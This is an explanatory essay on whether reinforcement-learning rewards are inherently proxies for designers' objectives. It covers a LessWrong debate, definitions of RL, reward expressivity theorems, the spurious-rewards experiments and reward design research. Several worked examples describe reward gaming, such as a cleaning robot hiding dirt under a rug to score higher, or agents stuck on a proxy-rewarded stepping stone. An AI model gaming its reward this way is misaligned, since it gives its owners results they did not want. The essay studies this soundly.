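# Does reinforcement learning require a reward that stands in for a more complex objective?

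## The disagreement and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward for what it does, and changes its behaviour so that the reward goes up. In engineered systems, a person decides what earns the reward. Researchers have used RL to build programs that beat the best human players of chess and Go, to control robots, and to train the language models behind chatbots.

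That decision matters to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Some writers in the field hold that a reward is by nature a stand-in, because the designer wants something too complex to write down and scores the program on a rough substitute. Others answer that when people want a chess program to win and give it a point for winning, the reward doesn't stand in for anything else, and that this is about as typical a case of reinforcement learning as there is. The two sides argued in 2023 in the comments under Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate on alignment. Their exchange relies on a few terms, most of which can be illustrated with a very small program.

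### A program that learns noughts and crosses

When a program learns noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), the program is the agent, and the board, the rules and the opponent make up its environment. Putting a cross in an empty square is an action. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. Training changes the policy, which may be no better than random at the start.

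The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to what the agent does or brings about. Here it gives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss, and 0 for every move that leaves the game unfinished. Training raises the expected total of these numbers, which researchers call the return. If the agent receives rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on after its successive moves, the return from the start of the game is

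G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 1 the return of a game is simply its result. With γ = 0.9, a win on the agent's third move is worth 0.81 and a win on its fourth only 0.729, so training will favour quick wins, whether or not the programmer cares about speed.

The program plays thousands of games. After each batch, its learning algorithm makes the moves that led to good results more likely and the others less likely. An RL agent isn't told which action was right, so it has to try actions and see what reward they bring. Supervised learning, the other common way to train a program, provides the right answer with each example, so the algorithm can compute its error directly. The reward channel is the physical or software path that computes the reward and delivers it to the learning algorithm.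 In this program, the channel is a few lines of code that check for three in a row.

Nothing so far depends on what the programmer wants. The designer's objective is what she wants, whether or not she could write it down. Papers use other names for it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical paper on how rewards go wrong, calls it the "true reward function" and contrasts it with a "proxy".

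Suppose that, against a particular weak opponent, a cautious policy wins half its games and draws the rest, while a risky policy sets traps and wins 80 games in 100 but loses the other 20. With γ = 1, the cautious policy has an expected return of 0.5 and the risky policy 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so training favours the risky policy. If the programmer cares about exactly this balance of wins and losses, her reward function is an exact reward, meaning that it ranks every policy available to the agent as she does. If she instead wants a program that never loses, she would prefer the cautious policy, and the same reward function is a proxy reward, which stands in for the designer's objective but ranks at least some available policies differently from it. Raising the penalty for a loss to −5 would lower the risky policy's return to −0.2, but a policy that won 99 games in 100 and lost one would still score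 0.94, more than the cautious policy's 0.5.

A trained program can also end up pursuing something other than the reward. Alignment researchers use "outer alignment" for the match between the training objective and the designer's objective, and "inner alignment" for the match between the trained system's own goal and the training objective. The dispute about proxies concerns outer alignment, although it grew out of an argument about inner alignment.

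### Cannell's argument

That argument was about human evolution. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warned of a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's abilities carry over to new situations but its alignment does not. He compared this to natural selection, which favoured apes that spread their genes (biologists call the measure inclusive genetic fitness) but produced humans who mostly do not try to spread theirs and who invented condoms. Cannell replied that humans are a success by that measure, with a score he put at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species.

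Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who also works on neuroscience, took up the point in the comments. He doubted that people could learn much about future AI from evolution, but he thought it was a useful counterexample to the belief that misalignment in RL is impossible. He saw evolution as an RL algorithm whose products can score very badly on its reward once conditions change. Cannell answered that the example fails because evolution is not an RL algorithm. He described it as an outer optimizer, a process that builds brains and keeps the ones that work, and said the RL happens inside the brains. This puzzled Byrnes, who thought of natural selection as rather like PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used RL algorithm) with a much less efficient way of updating. He quoted a textbook definition of RL broad enough to include both.

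Cannell's answer to that is the argument that concerns us here. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. If RL means improving a policy against any objective whatever, then RL is the same thing as optimization in general.
2. RL is narrower than that, and the notion of reward is what sets it apart.
3. A reward function is "inherently a proxy". Either engineers design it to approximate a more complex utility that they do not know, or natural selection evolves it as a workable approximation of something like genetic fitness.
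4. RL is therefore always an inner process, working on a proxy for the objective of some outer one.
5. Natural selection has no proxy reward, so natural selection is not RL.

The first two steps are reasonable, and Byrnes had partly made the second when he remarked that in RL nobody tells the learner what it should have done instead. Cannell agreed that the lack of such correction already makes RL less general than optimization. The third step is therefore not needed to distinguish RL from optimization, and its effect is to exclude natural selection from RL.

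It is also ambiguous between a generalization that the rewards engineers and evolution produce are usually approximations, which is plausible, and a definition under which a number that approximates nothing is not a reward in the relevant sense. Step 5 requires the definition, because if rewards merely tend to be proxies, a process without a proxy might still be an unusual case of RL.

Cannell's reasons support the generalization. He gave them most fully in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a follow-up dialogue with a critic who had posted as TekhneMakre. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. It cannot work out the genetic consequences of each thing it might do, so it pursues a complicated substitute that varies from person to person. Cannell wrote E(W) for the value of a state of the world W by evolution's measure and B(W) for its value by the brain's. Over time brains turn an initial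 world W[0] into a later one by optimizing B:

W[T] = opt(W[0], B(W))

Yet E(W[T]) was large, so Cannell concluded that the difference between B and E had done little harm so far. This makes clear what he means by a proxy, and how much computation E takes is a good explanation of why a brain would need one. But it gives no reason to expect a proxy where the real objective takes little computation, as in noughts and crosses, where there are eight lines to check.

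Another difficulty with the evolutionary half of step 3 is that a proxy has to stand in for something, and Cannell's partner in the dialogue ended up doubting that evolution has a utility function at all. In the earlier thread, Cannell described evolution's objective loosely, comparing it to the tendency of entropy to increase.

### The objection and the reply

Byrnes objected to step 3 by citing AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. He wrote that its reward depends only on whether it won the game, and that winning is all its programmers wanted it to do. Everyone agrees that AlphaZero is a central example of an RL algorithm. He added that it would be an RL algorithm whatever its programmers' motives had been.

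The afterthought is a stronger point than the counterexample because it doesn't depend on what some people at DeepMind wanted, which somebody could dispute. Two people could run the same noughts-and-crosses program with the same random numbers, one wanting the best possible balance of wins and losses and the other wanting a pleasant opponent for a six-year-old that loses now and then. The games, rewards and changes to the policy would be identical in both runs, but the reward would be exact for the first person and a proxy for the second. If RL required a proxy, we would have to say that only the second person was doing RL, even though both computers carried out the same operations in the same order, and that is very hard to accept.

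A reward function is a "proxy" in relation to what someone wants, and the definition of RL doesn't obviously refer to what anyone wants. Some related terms do. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes later defined reward hacking as getting a high reward through strategies that whoever set up the reward did not want. An observer can tell that training was RL by reading the code, but has to know what the designer wanted to tell whether a strategy is reward hacking in this sense.

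In his reply, Cannell granted that in a game the environment can supply the reward directly, so the "perfect 'proxy'" is identical to the objective, but he called this "hardly an interesting case". He added that a human designed the game's reward channel too, often as a proxy for some human concept. He also said that the tasks that matter for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or even for ordinary robots and self-driving cars, are open-ended, and that much of the difficulty in them is designing the correct reward.

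The first of these remarks gives up the definition, because a proxy that is identical to its target is an exact reward. One can still call it a proxy, as a mathematician calls a circle an ellipse, but then "every reward is a proxy" no longer implies that every reward approximates something or leaves something out, which was the part of the claim that mattered. The remark about human design concerns where a reward channel comes from, which doesn't settle whether it is accurate. A person wrote the test for three in a row, and the test is correct. Cannell's "often" also concedes that some channels are not proxies for anything. He could have argued that people who build game-playing programs want something beyond the game, but he did not, and the objection about motives would still have applied.

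### What is left to settle

By the end of the exchange, Byrnes and Cannell were answering different questions. Byrnes was discussing what RL is, while Cannell had moved on to which cases of RL matter for alignment. Cannell's position on that question still stands without his definition, because every reward anyone will use to train a powerful general system could be a proxy even if rewards are not proxies by definition.

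Byrnes seems to agree with much of this. In his later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he wrote that AI has external sources of perfect judgment only in narrow areas. AlphaZero had a chess simulator with a built-in checkmate detector. Programs that search for mathematical proofs have Lean, a proof assistant that checks each formal step. He listed fields with no such source, including law, military strategy, running a business, and working out how to build and deploy AGI so that the future goes well.

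The same worry about which cases count appears in the debate over a proposal by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton. As quoted in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, they suggest training agents on signals from the environment while users' feedback adjusts which signals count and how. They describe this as optimization on two levels, with the users' satisfaction on top. The proposal matches Cannell's picture of RL almost exactly, because the lower reward is a stand-in and the upper level exists to correct it. But designers have to add that upper level, and a learner without one would still be doing RL. A commenter under the same post remarked that earlier successes such as AlphaZero came in domains where designers could easily build environments that no agent could exploit. If so, the record of RL in games is weak evidence of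 how often exact rewards will be available elsewhere.

Still, Cannell's line between the easy cases and the important ones is not quite right. In his review, Byrnes counts programming problems with automatic tests among the areas of perfect judgment. He notes that developers probably trained reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 on problems with known answers, hoping that the skill would carry over to problems without known answers. It did to some extent in science and mathematics, but he had heard that the models got slightly worse at poetry. Systems like these are of interest for alignment, and parts of their training use rewards that are more like checkmate than like a score for good driving.

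The cases that matter therefore depend on what people build and how they score it, and can change from year to year. The question of definition should be easier, since one accepted case of RL with an exact reward is enough to show that RL does not require a proxy by definition. Byrnes has the stronger arguments on this point in the thread. But he appealed to what everyone agrees about AlphaZero, and he had also said that he was unsure exactly how RL is defined and did not think the field had standardized the definition.

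## How reinforcement learning is defined

Byrnes was right that the field has no single definition of reinforcement learning. Researchers' definitions differ in how broad they are and in whether the term names a problem or a family of methods. None of the usual ones requires the reward to stand in for anything else. This does not settle Cannell's worry that, without such a requirement, RL is just another word for optimization.

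### Definitions in use

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, define RL as learning how to map situations to actions "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". In the most interesting cases, an action affects later situations and rewards as well as the immediate reward. They also note that the name refers to a problem, the methods that solve it and the field that studies both, and say that failing to distinguish the problem from the methods causes many confusions.

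They first define the problem, which is to control a Markov decision process that the agent doesn't fully know. Such a process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule p(s′, r | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ and reward r. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. They then define an RL method as any method well suited to such problems. The reward is given as part of the problem, and the definition doesn't include what the designer wanted.

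Sutton and Barto discuss designers when giving advice, not when defining reinforcement learning. They say a reward should convey what the designer wants and leave the agent to find out how to achieve it. For example, a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because if it were also rewarded for captures, it might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game.

This advice is hard to reconcile with the view that a reward is a proxy by definition. Suppose a programmer wants her program only to win a game, but has been rewarding it for captures. She then follows the textbook and rewards only wins, which replaces a proxy reward with an exact one. If RL required a proxy, this change would mean she was no longer doing RL, even though she was following standard advice on how to do it well.

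The general AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which Byrnes quoted to Cannell, also defines a task, in which the learner has to use the rewards it observes to find an optimal or nearly optimal policy for its environment. "Optimal" means having the highest expected return. Reading it as "best for the designer" would make the match between reward and objective part of the definition, but that match could still be perfect. Russell and Norvig add that RL might be considered to encompass all of AI.

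The blogger nostalgebraist accepts this broad definition. He calls RL a problem statement rather than a technique. In his view, describing a task as RL means putting it in a form that a mechanical optimizer can work on. He holds that anyone who tries to say in the most general terms what doing a task well means will end up writing down the RL problem.

Byrnes has a narrower idea of reinforcement learning, which he offers as a loose description of typical cases. In these cases, some of the system's outputs are better than others, but nobody knows, even afterwards, what any particular output should have been. The system therefore has to explore by trying things and then doing more of what worked. The ranking of outputs and the missing answers are features of the problem, while exploration is part of a method for dealing with it.

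By these criteria, learning to play a video game, control a damaged robot or design a chip is RL. Training an image classifier on labelled photographs isn't, because each photograph comes with the correct answer. The first stage of training a language model isn't RL either, because the model learns to predict the next word of existing text, which already contains the answer. An exhaustive search through a simple, fully known set of possibilities also doesn't count, because it doesn't need to explore.

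In Byrnes's description, the learner isn't told the right action. The reward therefore gives it less information than a teacher would, but can still be a perfectly accurate score of what the designer wants. A chess program that has just lost, for example, isn't given the moves it should have played, though the result of the game is not in doubt. So Cannell's step in the thread from missing answers to proxies doesn't follow.

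### What a reward can express

Sutton's reward hypothesis says that anything we would call a goal or a purpose can be described as maximizing the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time. If the hypothesis were true without exception, every designer's objective could be expressed exactly as a reward, although finding that reward might still be hard.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal has to be like for this to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the agent observes and does. Because chance affects what happens, the preferences also have to cover gambles between histories. The authors start from four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, placed on rational preferences.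 For a designer who ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, they come to this:

- Completeness: she can compare any two gambles, even if only to say that she is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: since she prefers a win to a draw, she also prefers a gamble between a win and a loss to one between a draw and a loss at the same odds.
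- Continuity: at some odds, a gamble between a win and a loss is exactly as good to her as a certain draw.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these conditions if and only if some utility function u assigns each history a number such that the designer always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The reward for a new event t after a history h can then be defined as the change in utility, u(h followed by t) − u(h). These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty history at the start, so they represent the designer's preferences exactly.

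The catch is that this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it. The standard kind of reward in RL is a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action. To guarantee one, the authors add a fifth condition that they call temporal γ-indifference. Take two histories A and B, and put the same event t in front of both. The condition requires the difference in their utilities to change only by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which may depend on t but not on A or B:

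u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, and r(t) stands for the utility of t alone, this becomes

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

which is the familiar form of a return: a reward now, plus the discounted value of what follows. The main theorem of Bowling and colleagues is that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if a Markov reward and a discount of this kind express them completely. The discount need not be one fixed number. A γ of 1 throughout gives a plain total, a constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a γ of 0 can mark the end of an episode.

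Some goals fail the test. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, David Abel and colleagues had treated a goal as a ranking of policies and found rankings that no Markov reward can produce. It takes only two rooms to see how this happens. A robot goes back and forth between room 1 and room 2, and in each it presses a left or a right button. Its designer wants it to press the same button in both rooms and doesn't care which. Write LL for the policy of pressing left in both, LR for left in room 1 and right in room 2, and so on. If the reward depends only on the current room and button, the returns must satisfy

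return(LL) + return(RR) = return(LR) + return(RL)

because each side contains the same four room-and-button payments. The two policies she wants therefore can't both score higher than the two she doesn't want. The fifth condition fails here too. Taken alone, left and right in room 2 are equally good to her, but after a left in room 1 a second left is better. The difference has gone from zero to something positive, and no discount factor can do that.

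In this case, letting the robot observe which button it pressed last fixes the problem. A reward of 1 for each repeat then ranks the four policies correctly. The goal therefore has an exact reward, but that reward isn't a function of the current room and button alone.

Bowling and colleagues object to the earlier approach for a different reason. They argue that if a goal is just a ranking of policies, the agent needs very little intelligence, since it can simply carry out the policy that defines the goal. They prefer to state goals as desirable histories, without reference to any particular environment, and leave the agent to work out which behaviour brings them about. Some goals stated this way still have no Markov reward, such as the robot's goal, which breaks the fifth condition.

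A goal can also break one of the four older conditions. The programmer who wants a noughts-and-crosses program that never loses may mean this strictly, so that no number of extra wins could make up for any added chance of a loss. Then no gamble between a win and a loss is exactly as good to her as a draw, and continuity fails. If the reward for a loss is −L, a policy that loses a fraction ε of its games and wins the rest has a return of 1 − ε − Lε. This is more than the cautious policy's 0.5 whenever ε is below 0.5/(1 + L), which is one game in 2,002 when L is 1,000. If there are policies with arbitrarily small risks of losing, no finite penalty ranks them all as she does, although a large one may well be good enough in practice.

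Cannell's claim that a reward is inherently a proxy is therefore false for a goal that meets the five conditions. If a goal breaks one of them, a Markov reward can only approximate it, which supports his view better than the arguments he gave. But the ordinary goal of getting as many wins and as few losses as possible meets all five.

The theorem also doesn't show that a designer knows her own preferences well enough to write the reward down. Bowling and colleagues mention an efficient algorithm for constructing the reward, but it requires the preferences as input. Someone who wants a "helpful" household robot probably could not compare every pair of days of the robot's behaviour, which was Cannell's more practical concern.

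### Purposes, novelty and random numbers

Bowling and colleagues distinguish between preferences held by a designer and preferences held by the agent that does the maximizing. Their main theorem starts from the second case, where there may be no designer for the reward to serve. Most discussions of alignment involve a designer, though, so one might still want the definition of reinforcement learning to include the designer's purpose.

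The noughts-and-crosses program that two people run for different reasons, with identical results, is evidence against Cannell's definition. A defender of Cannell could answer that the term "reinforcement learning" may depend on purpose, just as two identical lumps of iron can be a doorstop and a paperweight because their owners use them differently. But that would be strange. If the programmer started training with an exact reward for what she wanted, then decided partway through that she would rather have a program that never loses, her computer would begin doing RL when she changed her mind, even though nothing it was computing had changed.

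The theory of RL has no use for the extra condition either. Much of it rests on the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γv(s′)]

Here v(s) is the agent's expected return from state s if it follows policy π, and π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in that state. The equation averages the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state over every possible action and outcome. Its solution depends only on the policy, the environment's probabilities, the rewards and the discount, so the reason someone chose those rewards doesn't affect it.

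Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto described RL theory as "completely insensitive" to the source of rewards. They still took the question of where rewards come from seriously, since their own work was about rewards that an outer process selects, much as in Cannell's picture. They could study that process without making it part of the definition of RL.

Rewards for novelty are a better case for Cannell, but whether they are stand-ins again depends on what people want from the program. A programmer can reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, or for getting better at predicting what will happen, without any outside task. Sutton and Barto describe such signals as a computational form of curiosity and hope they will lead agents to skills that are useful later. A programmer who uses one for that reason is using novelty as a stand-in for usefulness. But if someone simply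 wants a program that wanders through a virtual world looking for things it hasn't seen, the same signal could capture exactly what she wants.

A random reward is a sharper test because it doesn't approximate anything. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO, an RL algorithm that samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In one experiment, the reward was randomly 1 or 0, regardless of the answer. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the researchers rewarded correct answers. Rewarding wrong answers raised the score by 24.1 points. Llama and OLMo models often gained little or nothing from such rewards.

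The proposed explanation is that GRPO, the training algorithm, limits how far one update can move the probability of an answer, and this limit can strengthen the model's existing tendencies even when rewards are random. Without the limit, the pushes towards and away from any given answer should cancel out on average. Qwen often reasoned by writing code, which it didn't run, and answers with such code tended to be correct. During training, the share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%.

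Mingqi Wu and colleagues later cast doubt on the benchmark in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the same Qwen model could reproduce the rest word for word more than half the time, which suggests that it had already seen many of the problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards helped and random ones did not. So the gain in *Spurious Rewards* is poor evidence that random rewards can teach a model mathematics.

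Whether the gain was real hardly matters for the definition. The researchers ran a standard RL algorithm with a reward that tracked nothing, so if RL is a family of methods, this was RL without a proxy. In Sutton and Barto's sense, it is a legitimate but trivial RL problem, since every policy has the same expected return and is therefore optimal. By Byrnes's criteria, it is doubtful that this counts as RL, because the reward doesn't make any answer better than another. One can reasonably refuse to call it RL for that reason, but the same reason wouldn't exclude chess, where the reward makes winning better than losing.

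### Is RL without proxies too broad?

Cannell's first premise, that a broad enough definition turns RL into optimization in general, is more convincing than what he used it to argue. While nostalgebraist accepts that result, a participant in another LessWrong discussion drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that one must either deny that model-based RL is RL or accept a definition so broad that the term is close to useless. In model-based RL, the agent uses a model of its environment to plan ahead. One example is MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns such a model for itself, and few researchers would want to exclude it from RL.

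Byrnes gave his three marks in reply, and they do narrow the definition. MuZero still counts as reinforcement learning, but much of machine learning does not, including pretraining, which was then the most expensive stage of making a language model. The distinction also matters in practice, because designers are less able to predict what answers a system will reach when it has to find them itself. One can guess roughly how a model trained only to continue internet text will continue a given passage, because the result will resemble other internet text. But nobody can tell from MuZero's source code which chess strategies it will learn, only that they will probably win.

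Another participant accepted that MuZero was RL but thought the label was not very informative. He argued that risk depends on how far the optimizer can depart from what its designers had in mind. He described a range from an impossibly powerful computer that tries every possible policy to ordinary training on examples. He placed MuZero closer to training on examples because the structure of the game guides its search, and he was confident that it would not become a general intelligence that seeks control of the world. Byrnes replied that a method could have enough structure to work and still find solutions its programmers never imagined. The other participant agreed that this was possible. They still differed in emphasis, but both explained their concerns without relying on the idea of a proxy.

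One of Byrnes's marks of RL is the absence of right answers. Taken literally, this would exclude noughts and crosses, because a computer can work out the best move in every position. But a program that learns the game by playing is a textbook case of RL, while one that learns from a table of best moves is doing supervised learning. The mark should therefore be that the learner isn't given the right answers during training, even if someone could have supplied them.

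The marks also fit some methods that most people would call optimization rather than RL. For example, an engineer might vary the shape of an antenna at random and keep whatever works best in a simulator. Some designs are better than others, there is no right answer to copy, and the engineer has to explore. Sutton and Barto's description helps to exclude this case, because it has an agent that responds to situations and affects the ones it meets later. But they also treat problems with only a single situation as simple cases of RL, so the border is vague, and Cannell is right to that extent.

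Requiring a proxy would not make the definition of reinforcement learning clearer. The antenna engineer's search would qualify, because her simulator only approximates how the antenna will perform on a real roof. Much supervised learning would qualify too. For example, a hospital that trains a program on doctors' past diagnoses wants it to detect disease, but the diagnoses are an imperfect record of who was ill. People use proxies whenever they optimize something they can measure in place of what they want. The requirement would also exclude a chess program rewarded for winning, because winning is the actual objective.

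## What makes a reward a proxy

Writers on reinforcement learning use "proxy" for at least three things. It can mean a stand-in for an objective that nobody knows how to write down, or a signal that a designer chose because agents learn from it more easily. It can also mean a drive such as thirst, which evolved because animals that had it tended to leave more offspring. Cannell based the claim that every reward is a proxy on engineers' approximations and evolved drives, which depart from the objective for different reasons. If rewards are judged by how they rank the available policies, a signal that is easier to learn from can match the objective exactly.

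### What the agent can do

Suppose a cleaning robot can leave a patch of dirt, clean it, or hide it under a rug. Its reward comes from a sensor that measures how clean the floor looks. Hiding the dirt scores slightly better than cleaning it, because cleaning leaves the floor damp.

| | Value to the owner | Sensor reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the dirt | 0 | 0 |
| Clean it | 9 | 9 |
| Hide it | 2 | 10 |

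If the robot is too weak to lift the rug, it can only leave the dirt or clean it. The sensor reward ranks those two options as the owner does, so it is exact. If she fits a stronger arm, the robot can also hide the dirt under the rug, and training will favour hiding because it scores 10. She then gets a result worth 2 to her instead of 9. The new arm has made the reward a proxy, even though the sensor, the reward function and her wishes are the same as before.

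A reward can favour the right policy and still be a proxy. Suppose the robot is clumsy, and half of its attempts to hide dirt leave the dirt in view. An attempt then has an expected reward of 5 and is worth 1 to the owner, so cleaning is best by both measures. A lazy policy that cleans three patches in ten and ignores the rest scores 2.7 by both measures. The owner prefers this lazy policy to the attempts at hiding, but the reward ranks the attempts higher. This does no harm if training continues until it finds the best policy. If training stops early, the owner may be left with a policy she likes less than one that training produced earlier.

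The owner could make the reward exact again by gluing down the rug, which changes the available policies but not the reward. She could also lift the rug herself and enter the score by hand. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to observe more than the agent does, so an exact reward can depend on things the agent never sees.

### Objectives that nobody can write down

The robot's owner can state her objective because there are only three outcomes. Alignment researchers are mostly concerned with objectives that are much harder to state. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, assumes that the true reward is in practice too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimizes an approximation. Van Roy (2025) explains in his lecture notes, *Reward Learning*, that there may be infinitely many states, and that specifying a reward for all of them would take too much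 time and thought, except in very limited domains such as chess.

These claims concern how hard it is to write a reward, not what a reward is. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the proxy comes from the same set of functions as the true reward, and its definition allows the two to be identical.

The reward design problem is a standard description of the designer's task. It has four parts: the true reward, a model of the environment the designer has in mind, a set of rewards she could give the agent, and a model of how the agent will behave under each. She has to choose the reward that leads to behaviour with a high true reward. Researchers call the reward she chooses the proxy, whether or not it matches the true one.

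Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned this problem around. Their robot receives the written reward and knows which environment the designer had in mind, and it has to infer what she wanted. It treats the written reward as evidence about her objective. To do this, it assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they are thinking about:

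P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the expected true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in that environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

In their main example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so she doesn't think about lava. Suppose the robot considers two possible true rewards that differ only in how they treat lava: one ignores it and the other penalizes it heavily. Since Alice's environment has no lava, the reward she wrote works equally well there under both. The robot therefore has no reason to favour either one, and remains as uncertain about lava as it was before.

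If the robot handled that doubt by maximizing expected reward, it would act on the average of the possible rewards and ignore how much they differed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had it choose the route with the best worst case. Suppose a short cut across lava gains 3 points if lava is harmless and loses 97 if it isn't. Its worst case is −97, so the robot goes round the lava.

The researchers tested this in a simulated grid world. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, but 5% of each test map was lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. The designer's reward was meant to give 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. A robot that took the reward literally ran into lava more often than one that used inverse reward design. Both did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the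 known terrains. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to infer the possible true rewards from behaviour planned on terrain the classifier had already sorted.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot using this method will avoid anything its designer didn't foresee, even a pot of gold. They assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features, and they simulated the designer, so the experiment provides little evidence about the mistakes real people make.

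Alice's reward could be exact on maps without lava if she had weighed speed against grass correctly. It would become a proxy on a map with lava, where the robot has routes she never considered. Giving the cleaning robot a stronger arm has the same effect, but it changes the robot's body instead of its environment.

### Means mistaken for ends

Some proxies fail more systematically, because people reward a step towards what they want as if they wanted the step itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables, when it would do better to look for healthier ice cream.

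They express the mistake using the difference between the reward of a state and its value. The reward r(s) is what the person gets from being in state s. The value V(s) also includes what she can expect to get afterwards if the agent acts as well as possible, measured relative to the long-run average. A proxy conflates the two if, apart from a shift or a change of scale, it equals

(1 − c) × r(s) + c × V(s)

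for some c greater than 0 and at most 1. One might expect a small c to do little harm, since the proxy only adds some reward for states that people have good reason to want the agent to reach.

Marklund and colleagues use a world with three states to show that it can be disastrous. The agent starts in a waiting state, which has a reward of 0, and can try to move to a stepping stone, which has a reward of −1. From there it can move to a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the waiting state. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and leaving the waiting state takes 98 steps on average. One round then takes about 100 steps and earns 99, an average of 0.99 a step.

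Now suppose the designer gives the stepping stone a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal. A full round earns 105, or 1.05 a step, but an agent that stays on the stepping stone earns 5 every step. Training on this proxy therefore favours staying there forever. That policy's true average reward is −1, the worst any policy can do. More generally, any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to this outcome if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough.

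The same thing can happen when a program learns the reward from people's choices. Suppose people compare pairs of single moves and pick the one that leads somewhere more promising, but the program is designed as if they were judging only the immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough data of the right kind, the learned reward will equal the value function plus a constant, so the program will have learned to treat means as ends.

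Van Roy uses this to explain an experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. People chose between short clips of play, and the researchers trained an agent on a reward learned from those choices. The player has to climb a ladder to get a key. The agent got stuck at the top of the ladder, presumably because people had favoured clips in which it was getting closer to the key.

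The severe result depends on two features of the three-state world. The agent can't return to the goal often, and it can stay on the stepping stone as long as it likes. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble in more complicated environments with these features, but their theorem covers only the three-state world. They also think their definition is too strict to fit most real rewards exactly.

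### Rewards that are easier to learn from

Designers often reward intermediate steps. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent that starts out acting at random may almost never receive it, and has little to learn from until it does. In the doctoral thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) lists informativeness and invariance as separate properties that a designed reward should have. An informative reward helps the agent learn quickly, and an invariant one doesn't change which policies are best.

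A reward can have both. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied potential-based shaping, in which the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that estimates how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the original reward R plus the discounted change in potential:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains by moving to a more promising state but has to pay the gain back if it returns. Consider what this adds to the return over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, and so on up to s_T:

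[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. The designer sets the potential of every final state to 0, which removes the first term on the right. If the episode never ends, that term approaches 0 as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, the policy doesn't affect the starting state, so the shaped and original returns of every policy differ by the same constant.

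Suppose a robot starts two steps from a charging dock and receives a reward of 1 for reaching it, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The designer gives the starting point a potential of 0.5, the point one step from the dock 0.8, and the dock itself 0. The first step forward then earns a shaped reward of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, stepping back to the start earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.35, and the final step to the dock earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

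| What the robot does | Original return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the dock | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Goes forward, back, then forward twice | 0.729 | 0.229 |
| Never moves | 0 | −0.5 |

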